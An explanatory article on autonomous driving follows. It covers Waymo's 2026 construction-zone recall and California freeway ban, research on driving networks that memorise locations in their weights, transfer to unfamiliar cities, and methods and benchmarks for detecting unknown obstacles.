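The car can act before it is sure of a closure. If driving into a work zone is 100 times as bad as changing lanes for no reason, the car should change lanes whenever the chance of closure is above about 1%. Seeing one cone is then more than enough to justify changing lanes, even if the map is right 999 times in 1,000.

### Waymo's freeway recall and California's ban

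Waymo's 2026 recall is the best-documented case of robotaxis entering closed roads. The company's filing with NHTSA describes 13 entries on three days. The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, the car failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove past it into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these entries on 20 April, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

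That wasn't enough. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a lane closure and into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade was probably in one of them. "It accelerated to highway speeds down this construction lane", he said in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*. He said the car kept this up for about 20 seconds with police behind it. Slade recalled the car going through the cones rather than between them. Accounts also differ over the Cruise car in 2023.

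Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to SFist (2026), the company said its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The failures were therefore rare per passage, though that figure isn't limited to freeways. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles able to use freeways without a driver.

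The filing gives two causes, missed recognition and too much priority on avoiding other hazards. The Phoenix entries fit the first, since those cars didn't recognise the signs. It is unclear from the filing whether the first, the second or both applied in the Bay Area.

The first version of the filing, dated 17 June, said little about the remedy. The amended version of 2 July lists several changes:

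- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and reduce the risk of a car entering one.
- Remote assistance can do more if a car does get in.

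Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

A little over four months later, on 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow down all the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

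California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones with people and equipment in them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported the DMV's observation that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones in May. Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

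Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued rides on ordinary streets and freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The ban was still in force around 20 November, when Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) appeared, and Waymo hadn't said when it expected freeway rides to return.

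### What part the map played

Neither version of the filing mentions a map, and the evidence doesn't establish that the cars gave priority to a stored map showing an open lane over the cones in front of them.

In Phoenix, the map presumably showed the ramps as open, and the cars missed the signs marking them as closed. A car without a map could have made the same mistake, because a closed ramp looks much like an open one to software that can't read the sign. The map may still have contributed by making the software more confident that the ramps were open. Waymo could test this by replaying the recordings with the ramps removed from the map and checking whether the software treats the signs differently.

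The map matters less to explaining what happened in the Bay Area if the cause was wrong priorities. The cars may have detected the cones but treated something else as more urgent. Slade described vanishing lanes and cars "all over the place" just before the car sped up, which would fit, but that is one passenger's account of one ride. In the terms of the cone example, the cars may have had the odds right but misjudged how serious each mistake would be.

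Waymo responded by improving the software's ability to recognise roadworks and giving it better advance information about where they were planned. The second change makes the cars rely more on stored information, though this is a milder dependence than following the map into the cones. There is nothing wrong with that, since human drivers also check for closures before they set off. But it suggests that Waymo didn't trust recognition alone to keep its cars out of roadworks, even after the update.

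It is not publicly known whether the US 101 closure in November was planned, or whether Waymo's systems listed it. If it was listed, the cars ignored or misused the listing. Otherwise, they had to recognise the closure themselves and failed to do so with the new software installed.

The November case also weakens Templeton's argument in Robohub that a changed street causes trouble only for the first car to reach it, because three cars entered the same closure. The times of entry aren't public, so the cars may have gone in close together, but a car that doesn't recognise a closure can't report it. If each car had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a given closure, all three would miss it one time in a billion. A shared weakness is much more likely, and the obvious candidate is their common software.

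### Data feeds from road agencies

Agencies have to plan roadworks, so they usually know about them before the first car arrives. After the May incidents, Scott Moura of the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, said that agencies were already working to put construction data into exchanges that connect directly to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life after his Waymo*. The Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for this data in the United States. *SAGE* (2026), a research system that predicts paths through work zones, cites version 4.2 of the format's specification.

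*Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (Waymo, 2026) describes a pilot in which data from Waymo's robotaxis helps cities such as San Jose find potholes.

New rules in California let emergency officials electronically mark an area as off limits to driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This works even if the cars can't recognise the emergency, because it changes where they are allowed to drive.

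A feed of scheduled closures changes the prior in the cone example. Suppose crews start late and finish early, so that half the listed closures are in place when a car arrives. One cone sighting then raises the chance that a listed lane is closed from 50% to 99.5%.

The same feed can make unlisted closures harder to detect. If it lists 99% of all closures, a lane that isn't on the list is more likely to be open than before, with odds of about 99,900 to 1. One cone sighting now leaves a 0.2% chance of closure, down from 17%, and two independent sightings leave a 29% chance, down from 98%. A car that changes lanes only when the chance of closure reaches 1% would now drive past the first cone. These figures hold if the feed is that complete, but an entry may be missing because the agency forgot to file it or because a water main burst an hour ago. A cautious designer would let a listed closure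 raise the chance that a lane is closed, but give much less weight to a missing entry.

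## Testing whether a driving network remembers places or reads the road

An engineer can check what an HD map or road-closure feed lists, but cannot tell from a network's weights which streets it has memorized. Researchers therefore test the network on streets that were not in its training data.

### How a street ends up in the weights

A network that learns to draw the lanes around a car from camera images may link lanes to painted lines, kerbs and rows of parked cars, which works on any street. It may also learn that a red awning beside a church means two lanes and a right turn, which is only useful on that street. Both links make the drawings fit the training images, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network has learned.

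A network that links the awning to a lane layout in effect stores an HD map in its weights and uses the image to identify the place. To remove an outdated street, though, a company would probably have to retrain the network instead of editing a map.

Memorising a street does a driving network no harm while the street stays the same, and may even help. It could cause trouble when the street changes, but researchers have hardly studied this. Memorisation can also inflate test scores, an effect researchers have measured in some detail.

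### How to run the test

Developers normally test a network on recordings that they left out of its training. That isn't enough here. If one car passes the church on Tuesday and another on Thursday, and only Tuesday's recording goes into training, the Thursday recording is new but the place isn't. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, set out a fuller test, which works like this:

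1. Measure the overlap. For each test scene, find the nearest training scene, and count how many test scenes have one within a few metres.
2. Build a geographic split. Assign whole districts to either training or testing, but keep every city and the main types of junction in both.
3. Train the same network twice, once on the original division of the data and once on the geographic split.
4. Compare the two versions on scenes that neither trained on. Comparing each version on its own test set is unreliable, because one set may be harder.
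5. Sort those scenes by whether the original training data includes a drive past the same spot. If the original version's advantage comes from stored places, it should appear at those spots and vanish elsewhere.
6. Repeat the comparison with a network that has no sensors and receives only the car's own motion. It can't recognise a place, so if it also loses points, the cause must be some other difference between the two sets of training data.

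### Networks that draw their own maps

Researchers first found the problem in online mapping, in which a network draws the lanes, road edges and crossings around the car from current sensor data, with no stored map. Thomas Roddick and Roberto Cipolla divided driving data by place in 2020. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of how much the overlap between training and test locations distorts results.

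They examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the two public driving datasets that most of this research uses. Both originally separated training from test recordings by time. That works for testing whether a network detects cars and pedestrians, which move, but it allows the same stretch of road to appear in both sets. In nuScenes, which covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, about 85% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres of six US cities, 42% did.

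Lilja and colleagues redrew the splits between training and test data so that the geographic overlap fell to about 1% or less, then retrained the leading networks. MapTRv2, the best camera-only network, scored 72.7 out of 100 for average precision on the original nuScenes split and 26.2 on the new one. On Argoverse 2, its score fell less, from 65.3 to 55.2.

The drawings also suggested that the networks remembered places. After training on the original division, one network drew a side road that didn't appear in any of the camera images and a lane divider hidden behind lorries and barriers. It used only the images from that moment, so these features couldn't have come from images taken a few seconds earlier.

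Researchers normally train on a fraction of the nuScenes images. Using more of them gave MapTRv2 four times as many samples from the same streets. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split. The extra images therefore helped the network mainly on streets it had trained on.

Unfamiliar road layouts could still explain part of the drop. A district that was left out of training may have junctions unlike any in the training data, and a network would do worse there even if it had stored no places. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the two effects. They compared test scenes close to a training scene with scenes further away, and matched the two groups so that their road shapes were equally familiar from training. Their measure of reliance on stored places is the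 relative increase in error:

O = (M_far − M_close) / M_close

M is the median distance between the lines the network drew and the correct ones. If M were 2.0 metres for scenes close to the training scenes and 2.5 metres for scenes further away, O would be 25%. For four networks, O was between 24% and 57% on nuScenes and between 7% and 22% on Argoverse 2, so the networks relied on stored places.

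They also did worse on unfamiliar road shapes. In the original nuScenes data, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with how unusual the road shape was (0.57) than with distance from the nearest training scene (0.38). A network that does worse only on unusual shapes should still drive well in a new city with ordinary streets, while one that relies on stored places may not.

### Networks that choose a path

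A network might draw a poor map and still plan a good path, so Poh and colleagues tested the driving directly. They used NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the first version of NAVSIM, a network receives the sensor data for one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. Software then simulates the car following that path while other road users move as they did in the recording. The maximum score is 100. Leaving the road reduces the score to zero, and causing a collision can too. Otherwise, the score depends on safety margin, progress and comfort.

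In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a geographic split that cuts this to 0.2%, and trained four networks on each split. They compared the two versions of each network on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

| Network | What it receives besides the car's own motion | Score after original training | Score after geographic split | Loss |
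|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | Nothing | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

The three networks with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points, while Ego-MLP, which has none, lost 1.5. Testing each version on its own test set would have hidden most of these losses, because the two sets contained different mixtures of scenes. On that comparison, the networks with sensors lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

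The networks lost the most points where a training drive in the original data had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere, and DrivoR lost 4.0 and 0.3. The gap was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. General familiarity with a neighbourhood would be unlikely to stop at 5 metres, so this is strong evidence that the networks had stored particular places.

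Latent TransFuser was an exception. On the geographic split, it scored 5.0 points lower where a training drive had passed but 2.8 points higher elsewhere. That gain came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore and disappeared when Poh and colleagues left them out.

Most of the six-point loss came from scenes in which the network failed completely. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of scenes after the original training and in 10.6% after the geographic split. Almost half of its total loss came from paths that left the road by at least half a metre.

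Two of the networks also draw a map, so Poh and colleagues could check whether they drew roads they could not detect. About 65% of the map area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something. The score is the area where the drawn and real roads overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road after the original training, and 0.54 and 0.48 after training on the geographic split. With the original training, it drew the centre lines of lanes slightly better on the hidden part than on the visible part.

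In one scene, the benchmark's reference map left out a drivable area that was visible in the camera images. The versions trained on the geographic split drew the area, while those whose training data covered that spot left it out, as the reference map did. This suggests that what a network has stored about a place can outweigh the image, which would be dangerous after a street changes. But this is only one example, and the street hadn't changed.

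A network can store streets without being given a map or building one internally. Poh and colleagues tested whether the mapping task, which trains a network to reproduce street layouts, was the cause by training DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser without it. DiffusionDrive lost 5.5 points instead of 5.6, and Latent TransFuser lost 5.8 instead of 3.5. DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Driving on Registers*, never had a mapping task. It compresses the images from four cameras into a small set of numbers and plans directly from those, without a map, but it still lost 3.4 points.

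SparseDrive, an end-to-end network tested on nuScenes, showed the same pattern. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 on a geographic split, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. But the geographic split also changed the test scenes, so some of the rise in collisions may come from harder streets.

DrivoR and Ego-MLP had only one training run on each division, so their exact losses are less certain. Poh and colleagues trained each of the other two networks three times on each division. They compared each network's runs on one division with its runs on the other, and the gap appeared in all 18 pairs.

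### The contrary result from Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, in August 2026, Löwens, Funke and Condurache had reached a different conclusion about DrivoR in *Driving on Memory*. The "memory" in their title is a file of compressed camera data from earlier drives, not places stored in a network's weights. The software looks up the data by the car's position, so the file is closer to an HD map. It takes up just 6.3 gigabytes for the four NAVSIM cities.

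In the main experiment, DrivoR received stored data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres instead of camera images. Its only other inputs were the car's own motion and route command, so it had no information about the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras, 86.6 with an HD map in place of the memory, and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memory.

A car can do this well without detecting other traffic partly because the NAVSIM test lasts only four seconds. If the recorded driver was already braking for a red light, the car's initial motion shows the braking. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer closed-loop routes, the version with memory but no cameras completed 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to traffic.

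Löwens and colleagues then tested whether DrivoR's normal performance, with its cameras on, depended on places stored in its weights. They removed all the Pittsburgh recordings from its training data and tested it in Pittsburgh, where its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They did the same with two towns in Bench2Drive, and the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

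Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser and got the opposite result. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which uses no sensor data, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the tests used different images. Löwens and colleagues used the second version of NAVSIM, which combines scores from two stages. The first stage uses recorded scenes. In the second, software rebuilds the scene from recordings and renders what the cameras would capture if the car were a little to one side or pointing in a slightly different direction. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes.

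In a recorded scene, the car is where a human drove it, often within a metre or two of the training drives, so a path stored from those drives will usually fit. If the scene is re-rendered with the car further to the left and turned towards the kerb, the same path could take it off the road, and the network has to work out a correction from the image. Remembering places may therefore help much less in re-rendered scenes. This fits the finding that the advantage faded within a few metres of a training drive, but nobody has tested it directly.

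The networks were different too. Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh removal with DrivoR. In their main test, however, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh places that the original training drives had passed, and only 1.4 elsewhere in the city. So DrivoR seems to store places, at least when tested on recorded scenes.

DrivoR's gain of 3.7 points could also easily be noise, because the first stage of the newer benchmark has only 174 recorded scenes from Pittsburgh. When Poh and colleagues ran DiffusionDrive on those scenes, the loss from removing Pittsburgh was 19 points, with a 95% interval of 12 to 29. It would be odd if removing a city's recordings really made a network better at driving there.

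To test whether these networks remember places or read the road, researchers could train DrivoR and Latent TransFuser with and without data from Pittsburgh, then report their scores on recorded and re-rendered scenes separately. This test wouldn't work for DiffusionDrive, which needs lidar data that the re-rendered scenes lack.

For now, the evidence that networks store places is stronger, at least for recorded scenes. It covers more networks and thousands of scenes, and shows where the losses occur. It is not yet known whether stored places still help a car that has drifted off the usual path. A robotaxi mostly stays in its lane, so everyday driving is more like the recorded scenes than the shifted ones.

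### What this means for robotaxis

These networks are all research models, and none drives a robotaxi fleet. DrivoR has roughly 40 million weights, and the original NAVSIM split has about 85,000 training scenes. Waymo has far more training data.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the number of different streets in the training data may matter more than the number of miles. The losses were smaller on Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area of nuScenes. But a robotaxi fleet drives the same streets over and over, and the extra nuScenes images suggest that this mainly makes a network better on those streets.

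An HD map could reduce a network's need to store street layouts in its weights, because the network can get them from the map. It might still store the places it trains on, though. The published tests don't cover this case.

A robotaxi company could check its system by leaving one district out of training and running the test on recordings from there. The result would be more informative if the company also turned off the HD map. Even a perfect result would apply only to unfamiliar streets, not to new kinds of events on familiar ones.

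### Driving in a city missing from the training data

Leaving a whole city out of training makes the test harder, because road shapes, signs and the side of the road cars drive on can all change. When Lilja and colleagues trained and tested on different cities, MapTRv2's average score on nuScenes fell to 21.4, from 26.2 on the geographic split within cities. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a similar benchmark for detection, mapping and planning, using all of Singapore for training and all of Boston for testing.

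*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results in the other direction. After training only on Boston, SparseDrive planned paths that averaged 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. Remembered places may have improved the Boston results, because the standard nuScenes training and test sets overlap so much. Part of the gap may therefore come from losing familiar streets rather than from anything unusual about Singapore.

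Some methods narrow the gap. In the same study, letting the network adjust itself during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the training. This cut SparseDrive's error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres when it was trained on Boston data and tested in Singapore, without using any Singapore data in training. These errors are about half as large as those in the other study, probably because the two studies measured them differently, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

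Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, asked whether a planner could learn a new city from its map alone. Their method, NOMAD, works like this:

1. A planner learns to copy recorded human driving in Boston.
2. Software builds a simulator from a lane-level map of Singapore, together with speed limits and typical traffic density.
3. Copies of the planner drive all the cars in the simulator. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
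4. Training adjusts the planner to earn more points, but penalises it for moving too far from its Boston driving.

The last step keeps the driving human-like. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

J = R − 0.08 × D

where R is the standard objective for learning from rewards, and D measures how far the planner's choices have moved from those of the Boston planner. Without D, a planner could reach its destinations while accelerating and turning in ways no human would.

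The Boston planner reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenarios when used unchanged. After practice on the Singapore map, it did so in 87% to 94%, depending on which stage of training the researchers selected. Most of this improvement came from staying on the road, as the share of attempts in which the car left it fell from 36% to 0.9%. A planner that had learned from 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios, without practice in the simulator, reached its destination in 55%.

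In the reverse test, the unchanged Singapore planner kept left in Boston, and one of its cars hit another head-on within four seconds. After practice on the Boston map, all four cars in the same scene kept right and reached their destinations.

Wang and colleagues also had the Boston planner practise in a simulated Boston. It then did somewhat better in Singapore than the unchanged planner, but far worse than it did after practising on the Singapore map, because it needed the layout of the new city.

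NOMAD doesn't show that a car can read an unfamiliar street, because the simulator has no cameras and gives the planner the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles. The method also needs a map of the new city, and training on that map may store some of the city's streets in the planner's weights. The researchers chose their scenarios at random from each city, so some test scenarios may be on streets where the planner was trained. Training and testing in separate parts of Singapore would show how much of the gain depends on this overlap.

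In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) found that practice in the new city isn't always necessary. Their planner learned entirely in simulation, without copying human drivers, on real street maps filled with randomly varied traffic. A version that had practised only on US maps drove on the left in Singapore about as realistically as one that had practised there.

One possible reason is that the simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane. In Singapore the lanes run the other way, so a planner that follows them ends up on the left. The Boston planner in NOMAD had instead copied drivers who always kept right. But TerraZero, like NOMAD, gives its planner a map and a list of nearby objects rather than camera images, so its success in Singapore doesn't show that a camera-based system would adapt in the same way.

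### What companies did before entering new cities

Wayve, a London company that uses no detailed maps, has the most direct claim to driving in unfamiliar places. In 2025 it published an account of taking its system to 500 cities. According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve showed that a large network can drive in a new city without local training data if the city is similar enough to those it trained on. The network still needed recordings of local human driving for cities with very different traffic.

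This is better evidence of transfer than the opening of a taxi service, because the network drove without an HD map or local recordings in some of those cities. But the summary gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how close the system came to the reliability a driverless taxi needs. It also doesn't explain how Wayve decides that a city is similar enough.

Waymo prepares each city in advance. Before its Denver launch, it spent several months mapping the roads, training the driving system and building local teams, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. The first driverless rides in Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas and Tampa were for employees only. Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public on 2 September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

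It is unclear whether "training the driving system" in Denver meant using local recordings to change the network's weights or mainly testing it on local roads. Waymo could also practise in snow there, so any new training may have focused more on weather than on streets.

Waymo has also started with human drivers abroad. It began collecting data this way in Tokyo in 2025, according to a Reuters report that Wang and colleagues cite. It planned to start the same way in Munich, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

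Waymo's expansion shows that the company can prepare for a new city quickly. But by the time passengers get in, the car has a map of the streets and the network may have trained on them, so the expansion doesn't show how well the network would drive there without preparation.

Tesla offers driverless rides in cities including Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). It is less clear how Tesla prepared for each city before launching there. The lidar-equipped vehicles at its Austin depot show that it took local measurements there, but not whether it retrained its network on Austin streets.

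Tesla may have trained its network on recordings from these cities long before its taxis arrived, since Tesla owners already drove there and the company uses data from customers' cars for training. A new service area is therefore not necessarily new to the network, even if Tesla never made an HD map of it. To show that the network can drive in places it wasn't trained on, Tesla would have to name a city whose recordings it had kept out of training and publish how often the car made mistakes there.

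## Detecting objects absent from the training data

A car can meet an object unlike anything in its training data even on a street that its company has mapped and driven thousands of times. Uber's test cars had driven one loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them struck and killed a pedestrian there in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its label for her and failed to predict her path.

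### Why a fixed list of classes fails

Many perception networks learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street images in which each pixel belongs to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. For every pixel of a new image, the network calculates a score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose that a network has only three classes and a mattress is lying in the lane. One of the mattress's pixels might come out like this:

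| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Car | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Person | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The network has no class for mattresses and its probabilities must add up to 100%, so it labels the mattress pixel as road with 94% confidence. Clean tarmac might score 10 for road, 7 for car and 6 for person, which would give the same probabilities because only the differences between scores matter. "Road" can therefore get 94% by fitting much better than "car" or "person", even if it fits the pixel poorly.

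A detector that draws boxes around objects can miss an object absent from its training data, such as a mattress. Such detectors normally discard any box whose highest class score is low, and an object that resembles none of the classes the detector was trained to recognize may get low scores for all of them.

A network trained with an added "unknown" class learns only what its examples of unknown things look like. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested such a network on unfamiliar obstacles. Its average precision was 9.2 out of 100, lower than the 15.7 from softmax probabilities alone, though it did somewhat better on whole street scenes.

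### Scoring how badly a pixel fits

The simplest remedy uses the probabilities that the network already produces. Each pixel gets an anomaly score, which is high when no class has a high probability:

A = 1 − max P(k)

If the three classes had scored 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the highest probability would be 40% and A would be 0.60, a clear warning. For the mattress, A is only 0.064. The method detects unfamiliar objects when the network spreads its probabilities across classes, but misses them when it assigns a high probability to a wrong class.

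Developers can reduce this overconfidence by adding images of unrelated objects to the training data and teaching the network to give every class equal probability on them. This technique, called maximised entropy, raised average precision on the same obstacles from 15.7 to 85.1.

The software also needs a threshold above which it treats a pixel as part of an unknown object. A lower threshold catches more of these objects but wrongly flags more ordinary road. To compare methods, researchers lower the threshold until a method catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels, then report the percentage of ordinary pixels it flags. This percentage is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95.

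Many of the mistakes are clouds and trees, which vary so much in colour and texture that they can look unfamiliar. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, tackled this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Their score combines three measures of how well class k fits:

A = 1 − max (0.7 Cₖ + 0.2 Tₖ + 0.1 Iₖ)

C is the network's confidence, T is the similarity between the pixel's features and the text for the class, and I is the similarity between the whole image and that text. Compared with Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method, this cut FPR95 on street scenes from 14.6% to 3.5%, but raised it from 0.2% to 0.6% on obstacles lying in the road.

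A detector can also avoid false alarms from the sky by searching only the road area. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that does this without retraining. On small objects in the road, it beat Maskomaly, the closest earlier method, by 50 points of average precision. But it may give no score to a bin rolling off the pavement until the bin reaches the road.

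A network trained on pasted-in objects can learn to look for texture that doesn't match the rest of the scene, because each pasted object comes from a different photograph. It may then miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the middle of a lane, because both look normal in a street. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from Cityscapes streets onto the road, so that only the position was wrong. Its network then searches for unknown objects in areas where A is above 0.1, which would still exclude a score as low as the mattress's 0.064.

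### Outlining anything that looks like an object

Anomaly scores tend to produce ragged patches instead of whole objects. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta, can outline whatever is inside a given box without naming it. A system called S2M combines the two:

1. A network gives every pixel an anomaly score.
2. The software draws a box around each group of high-scoring pixels.
3. Segment Anything outlines the object in each box.

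The outlines are cleaner, but an object that scores low in the first step never gets a box. DetSeg reverses the order, finding everything that might be an object and then discarding whatever looks familiar. It has to determine whether a manhole cover, a shadow or a flattened cardboard box matters, and an outline alone isn't enough for that.

Running several large models one after another also causes a delay that Mu and colleagues consider highly impractical for a car. At 45 mph, a half-second delay would add 10 metres to the stopping distance.

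### Marking space as filled without naming what fills it

To avoid hitting a mattress, a car doesn't need to know that it is a mattress. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that something fills each one. A basic version using lidar works like this:

1. Every cell starts at even odds of being filled or empty.
2. The software traces each laser pulse from the sensor to the point where it reflected.
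3. It lowers the odds for the cells that the pulse passed through and raises them for the cell where it reflected.
4. The planner avoids any cell whose probability is above a set limit.

The update is Bayes' rule again, as in the cone example:

odds after = odds before × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a cell is filled, judging by a single pulse. Suppose p is 0.7 when the pulse reflects from the cell and 0.4 when it passes through. If the odds start even, three reflections raise them to 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance that the cell is filled. The car then treats the cell as an obstacle to avoid, whatever the object is.

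Suppose a thin chain hangs across a driveway. Of ten pulses that enter a grid cell containing part of the chain, one hits it and nine pass above or below. The estimated chance that the cell is filled then falls to about 6%. Smaller cells would help, but they need more computing power and each receives fewer pulses.

A grid also can't distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock, and a filled cell doesn't show where its contents will go next. Newer research models predict filled space with a neural network. *UniUGP* (ByteDance, 2025) lists several, including OccWorld, which forecasts filled space and the car's path together. A learned grid can cover places the sensors can't reach, but its predictions again depend on the shapes in its training data.

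### What lidar adds and what it misses

Lidar can detect an object that was absent from the training data, such as a mattress, because its laser pulses reflect off the object anyway. It also works in the dark. In the Tempe crash, lidar detected the pedestrian as an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, while she became visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before. The NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the dashcam video suggested, so a human driver might have seen her earlier than she appears in the recordings.

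Lidar's main limitation is the gaps between its beams, which widen with distance. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and a tyre lying flat can fit between them. Chains and wires may return only a few pulses even at close range. Matt black surfaces reflect little light, glass lets most of it through, and polished metal can deflect it away from the sensor. Steam and spray, by contrast, return pulses where there is nothing to avoid. Lidar may also fail to register flat hazards, such as wet concrete, as obstacles.

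In August 2024 a Waymo test car in Atlanta hit a fallen utility line at 23 mph, according to an *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The line hung from a pole into the car's lane and lay across half the road. Lidar can miss objects that thin, but the collision doesn't prove that it missed this one, because the car may have detected the line and treated it as harmless.

### Test results since 2016

*Lost and Found*, a 2016 image set, shows small objects on German roads, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. It has only nine types of unknown object, two of which, children and bicycles, also appear in Cityscapes. *Fishyscapes* (2019) added labels to part of *Lost and Found* and created a second test by pasting objects into Cityscapes images.

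Chan and colleagues used only real images in their benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, and kept the correct answers private so that developers couldn't tune their methods to them. One part has 100 street scenes with 26 types of unknown object, including animals and unusual vehicles. The other has 327 images of 31 types of obstacle on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some of these images were taken at night or in snow.

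The table compares two of the 2021 results with newer ones from Mu and colleagues and from He and colleagues, who call their method VL-Anomaly.

| Method | Street scenes: average precision | Street scenes: FPR95 | Road obstacles: average precision | Road obstacles: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score (2021 test) | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy (2021 test) | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
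| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7% | 94.4 | 0.10% |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | 95.1 | 3.5% | 91.0 | 0.6% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.3% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |

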